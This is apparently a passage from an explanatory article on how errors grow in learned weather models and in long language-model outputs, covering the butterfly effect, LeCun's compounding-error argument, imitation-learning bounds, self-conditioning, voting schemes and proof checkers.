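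*WeatherNext 3* describes Google DeepMind's newest system, from September 2026, which makes hourly forecasts with surface values about 11 kilometres apart. It reports the best medium-range skill so far. The system takes in recent satellite images directly, which addresses the error in the initial state rather than the error in the steps. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that WeatherNext forecasts can give an extra day of warning for tropical cyclones.

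### Testing for the butterfly effect

In the Lorenz system, each extra digit of accuracy in the initial state extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, each extra digit extends it by less than the one before, because smaller errors grow faster. A tiny disturbance grows quickly in thunderstorms, spreads to larger scales and affects the whole planet after about two weeks. If the first extra digit added four days and each later digit added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed eight days. Meteorologists call this stricter limit the *butterfly effect*.

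Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the effect. They started several forecasts from states that differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the squared difference in wind grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. In Pangu, the difference grew slowly from the start, at the rate normal for much larger errors.

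In 2026 they repeated the test with six learned models and ran some of them both on graphics processors (GPUs) and on ordinary processors (CPUs). They also varied the initial differences to see whether the forecasts had a time limit:

| Model | Fast growth at first? | Limit on forecast length |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, 20 to 80 km grid | Yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | No | None |
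| FourCastNet, GPU | Weak | Unclear |
| FourCastNet, CPU | No | None |
| NeuralGCM, GPU | Yes | About 17 days |
| NeuralGCM, CPU | No | None |
| GraphCast, GPU | Yes | About 15 days |
| GraphCast, CPU | Yes, but weaker | About 17 days |
| GenCast, GPU | Weak | Unclear |

The fast growth in some learned models was numerical noise. It spread evenly over the map instead of starting where rain was falling, and in two models it disappeared when they ran on a CPU. The models use low-precision arithmetic on GPUs, and the rounding errors were probably larger than the differences being tested. Rounding errors also looked like amplification in the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

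All the 12-hour results come from a single starting date in June 2021, but other studies have consistent results. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ensemble models. Errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors well.

### What slow error growth means

A model with a lower amplification factor than the atmosphere's doesn't necessarily forecast more accurately. Suppose two real weather states are so similar that no instrument could distinguish them, and the atmosphere turns them into states a distance D apart. A model that barely amplifies their difference predicts almost the same weather for both, so at least one of the forecasts must have a local error of about D/2 or more.

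The difference matters to anyone using the model to study how far ahead weather is predictable. If the squared difference doubles once a day however small it is, cutting the initial error to a thousandth extends the forecast by about 20 days. The physics-based models reach their limit well before that, at 12 to 13 days. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question, although both kinds forecast about equally well.

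This hardly affects today's forecasts, because the butterfly effect dominates only once the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its current size. Selz and Craig mention possible exceptions, such as periods of heavy thunderstorms over North America.

### Why the growth is missing

Selz and Craig attribute the slow growth of tiny disturbances to the training data. A reanalysis differs from the real atmosphere by far more than the disturbances in their test, so a network cannot learn from it how such disturbances develop. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also attribute the slow growth to the data, but because small and fast processes are missing from it. They found the same slow growth in networks trained on data from a simulated atmosphere, which contain no observation errors.

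They isolated the effect in a simplified weather model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss function on different selections of the data. One network, trained only on the slow variables at every tenth time step, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Another, trained on all the data, reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth, and its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true one.

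Networks trained on reanalysis data could also forecast backwards in time. One remained skilful for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. A physics-based model run backwards becomes unstable, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out small differences, then amplify them. The backward forecasts are further evidence that the network has learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

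Hassanzadeh and colleagues see the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, where one-hour steps brought faster error growth as well as worse forecasts. This evidence is weaker because the one-hour network produced more small-scale variation than the weather data contain, so some of the growth may come from a badly learned step applied 24 times for each day of the forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't call this growth the real butterfly effect. They also argue that a learned model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one, and that leaving out the small scales is an advantage when forecasting large-scale weather.

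### Running for years

A climate simulation runs for years or decades, too long to predict the weather on a particular day, but it must remain stable and produce the right averages, extremes and variability. With their penalty for small-scale errors, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a learned model for ten simulated years on ERA5 data and for 300,000 simulated days, or about 820 years, on a simplified atmosphere. Both runs stayed stable and physically consistent, with correct long-term averages and variability. They describe the model as far from a complete climate model and have not proved that their combination of network and solver converges.

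Stability alone would be a weak test, because a model that settled permanently on the average weather map would be stable too, like the computed doubling sequence that reached zero and stayed there. Comparing long-term statistics rules out such failures, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that some learned climate models closely match the statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on.

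A learned model can match today's climate statistics and still respond wrongly to more greenhouse gases, especially if it lacks processes that control the response. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified learned models with missing variables that failed in this way. Learned climate models are often trained on data averaged over 100 kilometres and up to a whole day. This averaging removes many fast processes, and their absence helps a ten-day forecast.

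## Long generated answers: does every step multiply the risk of failure?

A language model that writes a long answer also takes its own outputs as input. In a weather forecast the error is a distance, and a slightly wrong map is still useful. With text, people usually ask whether the whole answer is correct, so we track the probability that it is still correct after n tokens. Whether this probability falls exponentially with n, as it must according to a well-known argument, depends mainly on what happens after a mistake.

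### The argument for exponential decay

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictures all possible texts as a branching tree in which the correct answers occupy a small part. Each new token has some probability e of leaving that part. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

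(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong after 69 tokens, and about 1 in 23,000 is still correct after 1,000. Reducing e to 0.1% moves the halfway point to 693 tokens. LeCun concludes on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions it needs: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and no later token can repair an earlier mistake. LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He still repeated at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

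The third assumption matters most. In the formula, e is the rate of mistakes that can't be undone, which may be far lower than the rate of all mistakes. A model that works through a problem in writing can correct a mistake a few lines later. One commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* thinks this alone refutes the argument.

Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of returning. Suppose each token takes the text off track with probability 1%, and a text that is off track returns with probability 10% per token. As the text gets longer, the probability that it is on track levels off at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%. If the return probability is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. In both models, a text of 1,000 tokens will almost certainly contain a mistake somewhere, so the 91% is useful only if the reader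 needs a correct conclusion rather than a flawless text.

### Error pile-up in training

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, also predict that errors pile up, but they argue from how models learn rather than from the length of answers. They start from measurements in which the loss falls as a power of the data, parameters or computing power used, with an exponent of about 0.1 at best. Reducing the loss to a tenth would therefore take ten billion times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples and is known for converging slowly, needs only a hundred times as many samples to reduce its error to a tenth.

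Coveney and Succi attribute the small exponents to the way networks learn. Nonlinear layers turn normally distributed inputs into outputs with other distributions, and without this a network could learn very little. In complex systems, such distributions often have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, and estimating a heavy-tailed quantity takes much more data. They call this the "resilience of uncertainty". Errors in the tails then accumulate, particularly when models train on text generated by other models. This ends in an "information catastrophe", where adding data reduces the information in the model.

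The steps are plausible, but Coveney and Succi support them mostly by analogy with other complex systems. A distribution can differ from the normal one without having heavy tails, and they themselves note that ReLU and its smooth relatives seem to protect against heavy tails. Loss is also a poor substitute for numerical error. It cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text, and they concede that slightly wrong predictions often do no harm. The exponents are still positive, so by their own account the catastrophe has not begun. The argument gives no failure rate per token, so it neither supports nor contradicts (1 − e)ⁿ.

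### Copying an expert

Distribution shift affects language models too, because they first learn to predict the next token of existing texts, which don't contain the models' own mistakes. Researchers had already encountered this problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert's actions.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for this case. If the program disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, and a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, then over T steps the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

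*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The program makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it is completely lost from then on, it also fails at all the remaining steps, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all values of t gives about T²ε/2 while Tε is small, and never more than T. For an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of bad steps is:

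| Steps | Lost after the first mistake | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the damage by about 90 if the program never recovers, and by 10 if it does.

Errors can grow this fast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a program that continues the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by looking only at its last digit. After one mistake, every later digit is wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 1%, the program gets about 29 of 100 digits wrong on average, compared with one if someone corrected its input each time.

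The growth is linear if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back within seconds, so u is small and doesn't depend on the length of the trip. If the car goes over a cliff, u is as large as the number of remaining steps, and the bound is quadratic again.

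This second bound also requires ε to be the error rate in the situations that the program itself gets into. Ross and colleagues propose a training method, DAgger, to keep that rate low. The program acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the program trains on all the examples collected so far. The pushforward trick for learned simulations uses a similar idea.

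Training on the expert's examples alone can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse programs that train with logarithmic loss, as language models do. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the program uses one set of parameters for all steps, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, the extra cost grows only linearly with length, and it doesn't grow at all if the total cost of an episode is capped.

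The reason is that longer demonstrations contain more evidence. A candidate program that departs from the expert in one episode in 100 will probably contradict at least one of several hundred demonstrations, whether an episode has ten steps or 1,000. Training therefore limits the chance of any departure in a whole episode, and the error rate per step falls as episodes get longer. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the loss relative to the expert. Small language-generation tests gave mostly similar results, though less clear ones.

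Quadratic growth can still occur if each step has separate parameters, or if the expert acts partly at random. The second exception applies to language models because writers don't always continue the same sentence in the same way. Foster and colleagues show that growth can be linear even then, under a condition similar to easy recovery from mistakes.

### Small errors that add up to a wrong token

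In LeCun's formula, a token's risk of being wrong doesn't depend on its position. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume instead that small errors in attention build up over a text and change a token only once they are large enough. Their model covers repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as adding long numbers.

They compare the language model with an imaginary one that solves the task perfectly. At each token, the vector from which the model chooses differs slightly from the perfect model's vector. The derivation follows the largest such difference in the whole answer:

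1. The difference has components in q directions, which stand for the plausible wrong tokens.
2. Each component is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²c^(2α), where c is the length of the task.
3. The answer is correct if the total length of the difference stays below a threshold τ.

With r = qσ²/τ² as a measure of the noise per token, the probability of a correct answer is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

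Here γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula gives the probability that the sum of the squares of q normal variables stays below a limit that decreases as c grows.

The exponent α depends on how the errors combine. As in long sums, the typical total error grows like √c if the errors from different tokens are independent (α = 1/2) and like c if they are correlated (α = 1). Raju and Netrapalli argue that they are correlated because the attention weights stay fixed while the model writes and a long number repeats the same ten digits, so the same error can recur many times.

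For q = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001. The last column is LeCun's formula with e = 0.46%, which gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Threshold model | (1 − e)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.999999999% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Short answers almost never fail in the threshold model, because choosing a token discards any error too small to close the logit margin. As answers get longer, accuracy at first drops faster than an exponential, but at great lengths it falls more slowly than one. For small y, γ(q/2, y) is close to y^(q/2) divided by q/2, and y is proportional to c^(−2α), so accuracy at these lengths falls as c^(−αq). With q = 2 and α = 1, a task ten times as long is a hundred times less likely to succeed. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which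 would make it ten thousand times less likely, but the expansion in the appendix agrees with −αq.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, three reasoning models from 2025, with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- a chain of small calculations, each using the last result
- choosing the non-adjacent numbers in a list that have the largest sum
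- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplying 7,869 by numbers of different lengths

The formula fitted most of the results well, but a constant, independent error rate did not. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the fitted accuracy falls to about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Flash and 115 for Pro. The prompt explained how to find each move, so a failure to work out a strategy probably does not explain the decline.

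The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model which method to use, its accuracy followed the formula's curve. This supports their explanation, but the fitted q was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens.

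The tests also don't settle whether the errors are correlated. Averaged over all tasks and models, α = 1/2 and α = 1 fit equally well, and the best value lies between them, at 0.74. The paper prefers 1 because it gives smaller values of q that are easier to interpret. The evidence that irrelevant tokens cause the noise is better. When prompted to label every digit with its place in the number, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary prompt.

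### Tokens that matter more than others

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drop the assumption that every token carries the same risk. Most tokens complete a phrase or repeat something already settled, and a few commit the text to a fact, a logical step or a change of topic. If k of the n tokens are of this key type, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

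They expect the error rate of the other tokens, e_non, to approach zero as context accumulates, so accuracy depends almost entirely on k. If k grows like the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of the length. If k grows like √n, accuracy falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing because no important decisions remain, accuracy stops falling too.

As evidence, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with a key error rate of 1%, counting only these tokens as key raises the chance of success from 0.004% to 40%. But if the share is 9% at every length, the number of key tokens, k, grows in proportion to the total, n, and the chance of success still decays exponentially, though eleven times more slowly. At 10,000 tokens, it falls to 0.01%. The more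 optimistic predictions require k to grow more slowly than the text, and a single percentage cannot establish that. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the predicted curves are not fitted to data.

### Models that read their own mistakes

The failure rate can also rise during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn almost always right. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

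An error in a running total carries over to later totals. To separate old errors from new ones, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This measures the local error, which rose from turn to turn.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even when the history had no mistakes, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose. They call this *self-conditioning* and suspect that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the way it began, which makes them likely to add more errors to a text already full of them.

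Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Larger models were no less prone to it. Models that reason before answering, however, were not affected by earlier mistakes and could complete many more steps in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps, while its reasoning version R1 completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of these models are more than a year old.

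Another remedy is to remove the history. *LEAD* (2026) describes a setup, used for the Tower of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with coloured pieces, in which the model sees only the current position, makes one move and passes the new position to the next call. The model can then no longer see its old mistakes and imitate them. But if it passes on a wrong position, the next call starts from it and has no record that would reveal the error.

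### How long a task can a model finish?

If each step succeeds with probability p and mistakes are permanent, a model completes H steps with probability s when

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to show that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a short test, but it increases the length at which half of all attempts succeed from 69 steps to 693.

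METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a similar *time horizon* for software tasks, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time was doubling every seven months. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

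A horizon at 50% doesn't tell a user how long a task the model can do reliably. That depends on the disputed assumption of a constant failure rate. Take an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Assumption | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Threshold model with q = 2, α = 1 | 6.6 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Constant rate, but 5% of tasks are impossible for the model | 2.7 hours | Never |

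In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Raju and Netrapalli, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped, which contradicts a constant failure rate. But both used short, repetitive steps, whereas software tasks differ greatly from one another. In a mixed collection, models fail the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate can appear to decrease with length even if it is constant or rising within each task. Measuring the time horizon at several success levels would help distinguish these cases, but the 99% horizon is hard to measure because it takes hundreds of tasks to observe a few failures.

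### Voting at every step

One way to stop errors from compounding is to catch them before the next step uses them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models had managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call of a language model that sees only what it needs for that move. It asks repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

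pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 99%, this has the following effect on the whole task:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average. Each vote added to the required lead makes the system reliable for about 99 times as many moves, so the number of votes needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ still applies to the whole task, but voting reduces e so quickly that the compounding hardly matters.

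MAKER completed all the moves without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason before answering. It also discards malformed responses instead of repairing them, because a mistake in the format often accompanies a mistake in the reasoning. (A short program can solve the puzzle too, but Meyerson and colleagues used it to test reliability.)

The method depends on dividing the task into small steps in advance, which is easy for this puzzle and hard for most real work. It also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. If a model chooses the right move only 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its success rate to 16%. Voting also does not always replace a better model. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage of larger models by combining several outputs of a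 smaller one.

### Tests and proof checkers

With a reliable check, the right answer only has to appear once, as in the Sudoku example. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This has the same form as LeCun's formula, but here the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. At p = 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

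Averages over many problems improve more slowly with repeated attempts. Results on a single mathematics or programming problem follow an exponential in the number of attempts, but results on collections of these problems follow a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that a small fraction of the problems have an extremely low chance of success on each attempt, and these account for most of the failures that remain after many attempts.

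How often the work is checked also matters. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If a test can check each step, the model repeats only the failed ones and needs about 111 step attempts in total. If the test can check only the finished solution, about one in 37,600 complete attempts succeeds, which amounts to almost four million steps. Programmers get the same benefit from testing each function separately.

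Proof checkers offer this kind of test for mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a proof consists of small formal steps, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Miranda points out that after a rejection, a model can go back and try something else. Like the residual in iterative refinement, the checker compares the current attempt with the original problem, so earlier mistakes in the search don't carry over into an accepted proof.

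In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. According to Live Science's report *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Even if each agent had written only one token per second, together they would have produced about 3.2 billion tokens. At one permanent error per million tokens, they would have made more than 3,000 errors, and an error-free run would have been practically impossible.

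The agents could pursue thousands of wrong ideas, as long as the final proof passed the check. The result refutes the claim that token-by-token generation cannot lead to long, exact arguments. It doesn't show that a model could write a text of that length without mistakes, or that its unchecked answers are reliable. Even in mathematics, the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

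### Errors that no vote or test catches

Proof checkers can't check the answers to most questions. A summary of a patient's history, a legal opinion or a forecast can contain a mistake that no program recognises, and later sentences may build on it fluently. Arbuzov and colleagues describe such errors as jumps to a different context, after which the text is consistent with the mistake.

Voting still helps with these questions if different attempts go wrong in different ways. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from taking the most common of several answers. But when a model lacks a fact or has learned a false one, its attempts tend to contain the same error, and voting makes the wrong answer look more certain. Arbuzov and colleagues know of no measure that would distinguish the two cases in advance.

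A few shared errors are enough to spoil a long task. If the most likely answer is wrong at one step in 100,000, a million-step task contains about ten such steps, and a larger required lead k makes failure at each one more likely. A second model can help only if it avoids the first one's mistakes, and two models trained on similar data may well share them.

Imperfect tests have a similar limit. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1% of attempts, and the tests accept every correct program but also 5% of the faulty ones. About five faulty programs then pass for each correct one, so only about 17% of accepted programs are correct. Further attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't improve this figure.
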